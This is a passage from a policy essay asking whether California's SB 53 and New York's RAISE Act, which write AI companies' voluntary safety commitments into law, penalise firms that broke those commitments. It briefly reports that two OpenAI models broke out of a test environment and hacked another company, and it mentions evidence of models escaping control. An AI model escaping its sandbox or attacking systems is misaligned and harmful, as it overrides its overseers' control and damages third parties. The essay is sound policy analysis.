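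Legislators could also have heard about lapses from groups that track AI companies' safety practices and promises. Two such groups, AI Lab Watch and the Midas Project, were registered supporters of SB 53. The September analysis does not quote either of them, so the printed record does not show how much their work influenced legislators.

### What the New York sponsors said

New York's law contains almost the same finding as California's. In the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate (2026) again credits the major developers with their voluntary frameworks but objects that "not all developers are providing information that is consistent and sufficient". This adds little independent evidence, because the drafters evidently took the finding from SB 53. The version that both houses passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*,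 has no findings. The finding appeared in January 2026, when the legislature was rewriting the act along Californian lines.

Bores wrote more bluntly in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, an opinion article for Transformer, that the AI companies "have failed to meet voluntary commitments and undercut each other on safety". He had just named OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and the preceding sentence describes what happens when competitors skip safety steps. A sponsor is therefore using broken promises as a reason for a law, as the second premise requires.

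But Bores blamed the market more than the companies, saying that no company wants its models to cause harm but that the race to market puts those that behave reasonably at a disadvantage. On this account, the law protects careful companies from rivals that cut corners. Bores also told CNBC, in remarks reported in TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, that "all the RAISE Act does is put those commitments into law". Bores was answering a lobbying group that opposed state regulation. The remark is a way of reassuring people that the bill requires little, much like the Californian sponsors' argument.

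The official press releases from Bores and the bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, give other reasons:

- When the bill passed the Senate, the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* cited scams, surveillance in China and OpenAI's warning that its models were close to helping novices make biological threats.
- In August 2025 the sponsors pointed to Europe's new rules, in the New York State Senate's *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*.
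- On the day Newsom signed SB 53, they said California had shown that safeguards were "both necessary and possible", according to the New York State Senate's *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible* (2025).
- When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) quoted Gounardes attacking "big tech oligarchs" who put profits ahead of safety, and Bores warning against leaving the future to "a handful of AI giants".

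The last of these is hostile to the industry, but a legislator can distrust large technology companies without believing that they broke a particular promise. Such distrust would have remained even if Google had published its model card on time.

### Other reasons for the laws

Legislators cited **growing capabilities** more often than any other reason. In July 2025 Wiener's office quoted the working group's conclusion that evidence of weapons risks and of models escaping control had grown within the previous few months. Much of that evidence came from the companies' own reports. OpenAI and Google in a sense helped make the case for regulation by keeping their promise to publish test results. A company that broke that promise by hiding its results would have given legislators less evidence to cite.

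When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that consequences for bad actors must be "clear and enforceable". He then appointed a working group. The committee staff described SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations, and the sponsors' letter matched the bill's main provisions to its report one by one. The Assembly committee passed SB 53 by 10 votes to none, so there was no close vote there for a new scandal to swing. The real obstacle was Newsom's signature, and he had accepted the need for some law before any of the four lapses described above.

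SB 1047 also influenced New York. Bores hoped to revive some of its ideas while the RAISE Act was still an unpublished draft, according to Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*.

Phillips-Robins and Singer write that supporters of SB 1047 wanted California to act if Congress would not. In summer 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI, and Wiener's office presented SB 53 as building on that vote.

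Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, and dozens of other groups, from labour unions to children's charities, registered their support. In New York, the Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said that parents had pushed the RAISE Act "over the finish line". Campaigners have an interest in claiming victory, so this account calls for some caution, but parents were presumably not motivated mainly by the Seoul deadlines.

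Broken promises could also have contributed to the laws. A missing model card could have made the working group's case for transparency more persuasive, and campaigners could have used it in private meetings. But the other four causes together would probably have been enough to bring about the laws.

### What the dates rule out

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Seoul commitments, so a breach of those commitments cannot have prompted this first bill. A breach of the White House commitments, which were then seven months old, could in principle have prompted it, but supporters at the time cited weapons, cyberattacks and the inaction of Congress.

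In New York, Bores introduced the Assembly version of the RAISE Act on 5 March 2025, according to BillTrack50's *NY A06453* (2025). Three lapses followed when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro later that month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April, and xAI missed its second deadline in May. These came too late to prompt the bill, though they could have helped it through the legislature. The missed Seoul deadline fell a few weeks before Bores introduced the bill, but he had already begun drafting it by that deadline.

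SB 53 is the strongest case for the argument. Until July 2025 it dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the transparency duties that month, after all the lapses of that spring, so the lapses could have shaped them. But the working group had published its final report on 17 June, and Wiener named that report as his source when he announced the duties three weeks later. The study by Wang and colleagues appeared in August, too late to have influenced the July text. It could have influenced the complaint in finding (l), but nothing in the record shows that it did.

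California's bills became less strict as breaches accumulated, which is the opposite of what we would expect if breaches made legislators harsher. SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to 30% of the cost of the computing used to train a model. The later bill, SB 53, requires disclosure and caps fines at $1 million. The governor's veto of SB 1047 accounts for most of this difference, so breaches may still have had some effect, but it was much smaller than the effect of the governor's objections.

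### Punishment, help or succession

Legislators had at least three possible reasons for writing the promises into law. They may have wanted to punish companies for breaking them, to help companies that had kept them, or to take a step that many people had expected from the start. These motives can coexist, and different legislators may have had different ones.

There is little evidence that legislators meant the laws to punish broken promises. The evidence is mainly the sentence by Bores and the late addition of the duty to comply. Legislators who wanted to punish a breach would probably have named one, and they would hardly have opened the law by crediting the major developers with good practice. They also did not give up on promises. In September 2026 Senator Scott Wiener, Bores and others asked the laboratories for a new agreement among themselves, this time verified by third parties.

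The documents fit much better with the view that the law was meant to help companies that kept their word. That view explains the talk of a level playing field, and the finding that praises leading developers and criticises the rest. Anthropic made the argument openly in a letter of support printed in the September analysis. It wrote that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many of its competitors already did, and that without it laboratories could face "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". On this view the law is meant to prevent future lapses under competitive pressure, and it would be useful even if no company had yet broken a promise.

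But few of the companies that were supposed to benefit asked for help. Anthropic is the only large frontier developer among the registered supporters, although OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all scored above 70% in the compliance study. Several technology trade associations opposed the bill or demanded amendments. A company can keep a promise and still want to be free to change it, so legislators may have intended to help careful companies even if most of those companies did not want the help.

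The July 2023 White House commitments were to last only until regulation replaced them, so every signatory had notice that a law might follow. Much of their content also carried over into SB 53. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) lists dangers companies should test for, including help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems and models that copy themselves. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes similar dangers, but not bias and discrimination, which the White House also listed.

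It would be too strong to call this a planned succession, because the White House was thinking of binding rules in general and had no authority over California's legislature. The outcome was also uncertain, since Newsom vetoed the first bill and Congress considered blocking state laws altogether. Still, the promises made the laws easier to write and defend, because legislators could require conduct that the companies had already described as responsible and feasible. They could do this whether or not the companies had kept their word. Wiener argued for SB 1047 on these grounds in 2024, before any company could have missed a Seoul deadline.

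California would therefore probably have passed a law much like SB 53 in 2025 even if every company had kept every promise, and New York would probably have passed its own. Without broken promises, the California Legislature might have left out the complaint in finding (l), and perhaps the explicit duty on companies to comply with their own frameworks. That duty is an important part of the law, so even a small influence on it would matter. But it would support only a weak version of the second premise, in which breaches helped shape a law that was probably coming anyway.

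## Is a new law a penalty for the firm that broke its promise?

The third premise, that codification costs the firm that broke its promise, could be false even if broken promises had brought about SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The laws do impose costs, probably the highest on companies that were not doing what they had promised. But they don't punish earlier lapses, the costs are tiny compared with the largest developers' revenue, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have at some point argued for such a law.

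### What makes a burden a penalty

Most philosophers who try to define punishment start from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Thomsen (2022), in *What is punishment?*, quotes the five elements of Hart's standard case. The treatment must be unpleasant, be for an offence against legal rules, and fall on an actual or supposed offender. Someone other than the offender must impose it intentionally, with authority under the legal system whose rules the offender broke. Brown Coverdale and Wringe, in *Non-Paradigmatic Punishments*, give a shorter version, in which an appropriate authority inflicts hard treatment on an offender in response to wrongdoing.

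According to *Rethinking Expressive Theories of Punishment*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment also expresses resentment and disapproval, which definitions of this kind leave out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) uses this point to distinguish punishments from penalties. A parking ticket is a penalty, because it may deter people from parking badly without expressing society's condemnation. A tax also takes people's money, but its purpose is not to burden them.

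The argument from codification needs only a penalty, since a fine can deter a company without disgracing it. A penalty here is a burden that an authority imposes on an offender for an offence. It seems fair to count a broken promise as an offence. Hart had in mind breaches of legal rules, and a voluntary commitment is not a legal rule, but Thomsen allows that people may be punished for other wrongdoing outside criminal justice.

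### Does codification fit the definition?

A legislature is clearly an authority, and new legal duties are a burden to some degree. It is much harder to show that the burden falls on the offender or is imposed for the offence.

SB 53 selects companies by computing power and revenue, regardless of whether they kept their promises. Brookings names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft among the companies the law covers. Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on the White House commitments, and all five ranked in the top six. Brookings names none of the five lowest scorers. Its list is incomplete, but a legislature trying to burden the companies with the worst records would be very unlikely to pick this group.

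The law's main duties also apply only to conduct since 1 January 2026. California's Attorney General cannot use SB 53 to fine Google for its late publication of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card in 2025, or xAI for missing its own deadline that May. Legislators could not easily have applied the duties to earlier conduct. The US Constitution forbids states to pass bills of attainder, which punish a particular party without a trial, and ex post facto laws, which punish conduct that was legal at the time. A statute fining xAI for its missed deadline would face a challenge on both grounds. Turning a promise into law can therefore hardly ever punish the breach that prompted the law.

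Hart's account also requires the authority to impose the burden intentionally, but California's legislators reduced the burden in their bill during the summer of 2025. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments to address opponents' concerns cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

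A defender of the premise could call this collective punishment. When a teacher keeps a whole class in because one pupil threw a book, people would still call the detention a punishment, even though most of the class is innocent. Thomsen leaves open whether punishment has to fall on the culpable. But the teacher is reacting to the thrown book and wants the detention to be unpleasant. If the school had already scheduled an extra lesson for that afternoon, the pupils would be wrong to see it as punishment. California's law is closer to the scheduled lesson, because Governor Newsom had accepted the need for some law before the lapses of 2025.

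A fine under SB 53 for ignoring a published framework meets every part of the definition of a penalty. But the state would impose it for violating the statute after the promise had become a legal duty.

### Any cost that follows from a breach

Deterrence may not require a penalty. A driver's insurance premium usually goes up after an accident. The insurer isn't punishing anyone, but a driver who expects the increase has a reason to be careful. Premise 3 could similarly mean only that a firm can expect breaking its promise to leave it worse off.

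Unlike an insurer, which raises the premium of the driver who crashed, a new law raises costs for every company it covers. A developer whose costs rise alone loses customers when it raises its prices, but it can pass more of the increase on to customers if all its rivals' costs rise too. A shared cost therefore usually hurts a company less than an equal cost that it bears alone, though how much less depends on what the company was doing before the law.

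A new law costs a company almost nothing if the company already does what the law requires. Anthropic, for example, already publishes a framework and detailed system cards, so it has to check them against the statute and fill any gaps. A company that promised the same documents but never produced them has to hire staff, run the assessments and write up the results.

This is the best evidence for premise 3, because the law costs a company that broke its promise more than one that kept it. But the extra cost is roughly what the company would have spent keeping its promise, and the company keeps whatever it saved before the law took effect. A company that never promised anything pays the same extra cost, so the cost depends on what a company was failing to do, whether or not it had promised to do it.

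**New duties** under SB 53 apply to every large frontier developer. Companies must send a state agency quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use of their models and run an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates. The White House and Seoul commitments asked for neither. But the law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 omits several of SB 1047's stricter requirements, including safety procedures before training, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely.

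The companies that promise most may face the greatest legal exposure, since the state can enforce specific promises more easily than vague ones. The essay *More on SB 53*, written while the bill was pending, argues that the whistleblower rules add a further risk, because an employee facing dismissal could claim retaliation and get a court to freeze the decision for months on very little evidence. It also warns that regular briefings to the board about internal complaints would create records for plaintiffs to use in other lawsuits. If these fears are justified, the burden will be heaviest for companies that employ many people to manage catastrophic risk, even though employing them does not suggest bad faith.

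**Lost freedom to change course** is a modest burden, because a developer can still revise its framework if it publishes and justifies the change. This burden, too, is heavier for a company with many safety practices than for one with few. The whole industry also bears a longer-term burden, because legislators can extend a statute more easily than they can pass the first one. *More on SB 53* predicted that California would narrow or remove the exemption for smaller developers as soon as it had the political will.

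### Published estimates of compliance costs

Published figures are scarce, and none measures what a developer has spent on complying with SB 53. According to the Senate's floor analysis of the bill, the California Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. Taxpayers bear that cost, and the $2 million annual cost is twice the maximum fine for one violation.

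The nearest thing to an estimate of developers' compliance work is for New York's RAISE bill. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025), a critic of the bill, asked leading language models to read it and estimate the hours a frontier company would need to comply. The answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart describes the first-year figure as effectively one full-time employee.

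These numbers are guesses by language models, and they vary widely. The version of the bill used for them also included regular third-party audits, which the final act omits. Even so, they give a sense of scale. An earlier article, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), cites official estimates for a Californian privacy rule that use a lawyer's wage of $100.61 an hour. 2,810 hours would cost about $283,000 at that rate and about $1.1 million at $395 an hour, the highest market rate in the article.

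The same article covers a proposed federal rule that would have required developers of advanced models to report to the Bureau of Industry and Security every quarter. The Bureau expected the reporting to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most fifteen companies. That is about 333 hours each if all fifteen had to report, or 1,000 hours each if only five did. The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations said this estimate was far too low. The chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company guessed that compliance could cost a company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year.

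Industry groups have reason to estimate high, and agencies that want to issue a rule have reason to estimate low. But the difference hardly matters to the largest developers, which can easily afford even the highest of these estimates. The cost may also fall, since the companies covered by SB 53 build models that could do some of the compliance work. *Automated Compliance* (2026) argues that AI progress will make some compliance tasks cheaper, and suggests that some regulations should take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work.

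### How large are the fines?

OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a November article in The Next Web. That is about $75,000 a minute, so the maximum SB 53 fine for one violation equals roughly 13 minutes of revenue. The table shows the same calculation for other fines that legislators have enacted or considered. According to Cooley, the original RAISE Act set a maximum of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, before the 2026 amendments cut both by 90%.

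| Maximum fine | Amount | Time OpenAI needs to take in that much |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 13 minutes |
| Amended RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 40 minutes |
| SB 53, draft of July 2025 | $10 million | 2 hours 12 minutes |
| Original RAISE Act, later violations | $30 million | 6 hours 37 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of yearly turnover | 11 days |

The comparison shows that the fine might matter little in a decision about a release, although revenue is not profit and OpenAI is losing money. If launching a model a month early raised that month's revenue by 1%, OpenAI would take in about $33 million more. The state would have to prove more than thirty violations, each fined at the maximum, to cancel that gain.

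Yet the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed the fine. In a letter quoted in the committee's September analysis, they called $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. They may have been thinking of smaller companies or of many violations at once. A lawsuit would also bring legal fees and a public accusation from the Attorney General that the company ignored its own safety rules. Such an accusation is the kind of condemnation Feinberg had in mind, and it could easily cost a company that sells to governments and banks more than $1 million. A company risks this condemnation only if it breaks the law after the law takes effect.

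### Who gains from the law?

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how in 1983, under the name "raising rivals' costs". Suppose a rule adds $1 to a large firm's cost of serving each customer and $5 to its smaller rivals' cost. The rivals raise their prices or serve fewer people. If this pushes the market price up by $3, the large firm makes $2 more on each customer it keeps, after its own $1 cost. In general, the firm gains if the price it can charge for the same output rises by more than its average cost.

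The cost of a disclosure law is mostly fixed, because writing a framework takes about as much work for a thousand users as for a billion. A fixed cost affects prices less than one that grows with the number of users, but it can discourage small companies from entering the market. Compliance costs of $1.1 million a year would be about 0.2% of revenue for a company taking in $600 million and 0.003% for one taking in $40 billion. The smaller company bears a much larger burden relative to its revenue, but 0.2% is unlikely to drive anyone out of business, and SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from its main duties. The present law is therefore a weak barrier to start-ups.

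The law may do slightly more to discourage large companies in other industries from training frontier models. *More on SB 53* cites a count of about 9,100 US companies with sales above $500 million. If one of them, such as a bank, trained its own frontier model, it would become a large frontier developer, but it can avoid this by licensing someone else's model. That helps the existing developers, although according to the essay almost all such companies will probably license models anyway because building one is so expensive.

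Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. Anthropic (2025) said the company would prefer federal rules but that powerful AI "won’t wait for consensus in Washington". Its letter to the committee praised the exemptions for smaller companies, so it was evidently concerned about large rivals rather than seeking a barrier against start-ups. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that on 19 December Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply. The law costs a company in this position little and gives it some protection from being undercut.

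OpenAI changed its position. In August 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom with a subject line asking that compliance with federal and international frameworks count under state law (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). The next day, OpenAI (2025) warned in a post that a "patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without improving safety. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, writes that the company lobbied against SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that it did not support the bill until Newsom had signed it. OpenAI is not on the committee's list of registered opponents.

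On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, a month after two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. According to The Next Web, no other major AI laboratory had yet asked for changes to SB 53. The legislative session was almost over, and it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

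One explanation is that OpenAI wanted a regulatory moat, meaning rules that protect an established company by burdening its competitors. OpenAI had said that its own new safeguards came at "great cost and delays to frontier research" and needed a meaningful amount of computing power. Once it had paid for them, a law requiring every developer to have similar safeguards would add little to its costs but a lot to those of a rival that had not started building them. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules would push more costs onto smaller and newer developers. OpenAI had argued in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often could not.

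OpenAI may also have been responding to a real risk. Its request closely matched what had just gone wrong, and SB 53 had not required it to disclose the incident. It had already paused some of its own training, which slowed it down whether or not California acted. Nathan Calvin, who had followed and criticized OpenAI's dealings over SB 53, welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers.

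A company worried about the risk, like one seeking an advantage, has reason to want its rivals bound, because it loses ground if it slows down alone. The request therefore doesn't show which motive mattered more, and Kimura thought both explanations could be true. The moat explanation also assumes that California would later extend the new rules to start-ups, since SB 53's main duties apply only to large frontier developers. Until then, the rules would mainly affect OpenAI's large rivals, some of which had disclosed similar incidents and might already be building the same safeguards.

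OpenAI may also have been trying to shape rules it expected to face anyway. In both 2025 and 2026 it wanted a single national standard. In 2026 it hoped states would adopt compatible laws that would eventually become that standard, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism". A company could consider a law a burden and still ask for it because it thought fifty different laws would be worse.

### Three firms

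Consider what the same disclosure law would do to three imaginary developers.

Suppose a developer promised outside tests before every release but skipped them for its latest model. It has a large monitoring team, which its rivals lack, and its lobbyists are asking for a law that makes monitoring compulsory. The skipped tests cause a scandal, and the legislature passes the law. The developer's costs barely change, while its rivals have to build teams of their own. The developer has gained from its breach, so the law is not a penalty even in the weak sense of a cost that follows from the breach. There is no evidence that any real developer has broken a promise to get a law passed. But a legislature that responds to a company's failure by enacting the rules the company asked for may reward it.

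A developer that ran every test it promised still has to file quarterly summaries, set up an anonymous reporting channel and have lawyers check each report. If a rival's breach caused the law, the developer bears these compliance costs because of someone else's conduct, and its good record doesn't reduce its new duties. Calling the costs a penalty would mean that a company can be penalised even when it keeps its word. The developer may still benefit overall if the law stops rivals from skimping on safety. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, seems to have judged that it would, though no other large developer registered support for the bill.

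Suppose a developer with $400 million in revenue has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it promised to publish a safety framework but never did. Because its revenue is below SB 53's $500 million threshold, the law does not require it to have a framework, and the Attorney General cannot fine it. If its broken promise helped bring about the law, most of the consequences fall on its larger competitors. The earlier draft's $100 million threshold would have subjected it to the full duties. Under the final law, those duties start only in the year after its revenue passes $500 million, and it can then write a framework that promises less than the developer originally did.

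## How vetoes, amendments and federal pre-emption shrink the threat

A company thinking of breaking a promise has to guess what law will follow, and that law may be much weaker than the bill legislators are debating. Governor Newsom vetoed California's first AI safety bill. Legislators in California and New York cut the maximum fines in their next bills by 90%. Federal politicians have also tried several times to stop states from regulating AI development at all.

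### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Both houses had passed SB 1047 by the end of August 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), mainly covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. The developer would have had to follow the protocol as written, and the protocol would have had to be detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was doing so.

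Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer could not have released the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked every developer's compliance each year. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have approved regulations updating which models the law covered.

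The vetoed bill's maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that is $10 million and then $30 million. But these fines applied only if the violation harmed people or property, involved theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped a promised test but caused no harm would probably have paid no fine, though the Attorney General could have asked a court to order it to comply. Under SB 53, the same developer risks a fine of up to $1 million. The veto therefore removed a far larger penalty for dangerous conduct, but not necessarily a larger one for breaking a promise alone.

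Under SB 1047, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could also have considered how faithfully the developer had followed its protocol, and whether the protocol was worse than those of developers with comparably powerful models. A company that did less than its rivals would have been easier to sue. SB 53 does not call for a comparison with other developers.

Legislators had already softened SB 1047 before they passed it. The draft in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), prepared for a hearing that June, would have created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' yearly certifications and accredit their auditors. It also required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models posed no unreasonable risk, while the final text required only reasonable care. One change made the bill stricter, moving the start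 of audits from 2028 to 2026.

The committee's staff thought the bill was undemanding, partly because its risk assessments resembled procedures that "these developers already claim to implement". The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed it anyway. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) also describes "staunch resistance" from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI.

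Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's scope in his *SB 1047 Veto Message*. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though he thought smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks. But he also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only law "may well be warranted". A company could reasonably conclude from this that another bill would come.

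The contents of SB 53 would have been harder to predict from Newsom's veto message. The bill has the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and adds a revenue threshold, so it still selects developers by size, which Newsom had criticised. Instead of changing that approach, it dropped the release ban, the shutdown requirement and the Board.

### Seven weeks of changes to SB 53

Amendments first made SB 53 stricter, though it was later softened. When the bill reached the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection on 16 July 2025, it required no audits and left the size of the fine blank. Wiener agreed to add yearly independent audits from 2030, a duty to report when a model first crossed one of the developer's danger thresholds, and fines that rose with the seriousness of the violation.

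By 5 September most of this had gone. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the cuts in its September analysis. Besides the smaller fine, the loss of the audits and the higher revenue threshold, several less prominent cuts made it harder to find out about a breach:

- **Incidents.** In July, a developer had to report any unauthorised access to its model weights. By September it had to do so only if the access led to death or injury. If a thief copied the weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the theft alone would no longer count.
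- **Internal use.** Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they used in-house, only to summarise them confidentially for the state.
- **Contractors.** Only employees kept the whistleblower protections. An outside tester who reported that a developer had ignored its own framework would have no protection under the act.

Some changes made the bill stricter for companies. The July version gave a developer 30 days to correct a minor, unknowing violation before it faced a fine, but the September version did not. That summer, legislators also required developers to comply with their own frameworks. The final law carried a much smaller fine, but the fine was easier to impose on a company that ignored its own framework.

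The public objections came mainly from trade associations. In a joint letter reprinted in the September analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wrote that the "inherently subjective nature" of terms such as "specific and substantial danger" left employees and companies unsure what the whistleblower rules covered. They also feared that reports to the state could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses to criminals.

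In July the committee's staff had proposed the $100 million revenue threshold to spare start-ups, citing a figure from Anthropic's transparency proposal. The trade associations opposed exempting small developers, arguing that a small company could also build a dangerous model, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Legislators nevertheless raised the threshold to $500 million. The concessions did not win over the associations, which were still asking for amendments after the September cuts.

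### New York's version

New York's legislature passed a harsher bill than SB 53. The June 2025 version, published by the New York State Senate, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Unlike SB 1047's fines, its fines of up to $30 million did not require that anyone had been harmed or was in imminent danger. This was the most serious threat in any of these bills to a company that might break a promise without causing an accident.

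The amendments that Governor Hochul made a condition of signing removed the release ban and cut the fines by 90%. They also delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The original law would have taken effect in March 2026, 90 days after she signed it.

| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53, July 2025 amendments | SB 53, as enacted | RAISE Act, as passed | RAISE Act, as amended |
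|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost | $10 million | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None | None | None |
| Financial threshold | $100 million to train the model | $100 million yearly revenue | $500 million yearly revenue | $100 million spent on training compute | $500 million yearly revenue |
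| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The clearest reason for the amendments is that they bring the act closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises AI developers, writes that this could make it easier for companies to comply in several states. A developer could also fairly complain that the original act never defined an "unreasonable" risk. A court might have had to decide what the word meant after an accident, when almost any risk looks unreasonable.

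New York is weak evidence that threatened laws always shrink, because its legislators mostly adopted what California had already settled. The two 90% cuts are therefore not independent. Illinois, by contrast, kept its audits.

### Federal attempts to displace state law

Even a state law that the governor signs can lose its force if Congress overrides it, which is called pre-emption. The US Senate's vote in summer 2025 seemed to make this unlikely. But that November, seven weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws.

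On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so this one directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered too burdensome. It also threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money and called for a legislative proposal that would displace conflicting state laws.

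Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois went on to pass its law. But a company could now hope that a court would strike down a state law before anyone enforced it. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms. The order remains in place because it depends on the president, but from January 2027 any bill to displace state laws will have to pass a Congress that Democrats control.

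Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the most detailed federal proposal on 4 June 2026. Their Great American Artificial Intelligence Act was a 269-page discussion draft, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

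House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

In July Obernolte introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes the bill's purpose as replacing a patchwork of state rules with uniform national standards, which suggests that it too would limit what states can do. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026)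 reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Bills lapse if Congress has not passed them by the end of its term in early January, so the sponsors would have to start again under Democratic leadership, when a three-year freeze on state laws will probably be harder to pass.

### The accord of September 2026

The Trump administration has also returned to voluntary commitments. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with the president on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to deadlines. They are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls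 are due by 31 January 2027.

These promises are easier to check than most of those from 2023, since whether a company has an auditor on 31 December is a yes-or-no question. However, the auditors will start a month before the minimum standards are due. The companies have now promised a form of outside audit, a requirement that California's legislators had removed from SB 53 a year earlier.

The accord could weaken the threat of legislation, because a president who has just announced voluntary commitments can argue that a law is unnecessary. But the accord's deadlines fall just before and just after a new Congress takes office. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top that Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. If a company misses its deadline, a committee can summon its executives without burdening its rivals, whereas a new statute would burden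 them too.

### Could a federal law make the cost larger?

A federal law could be stricter than the state laws it replaced. Tech Times reports that the June draft would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, twice as often as Illinois will require. A federal law would also be harder to challenge in court than a state law, because opponents couldn't argue that one state was regulating the whole country's AI industry.

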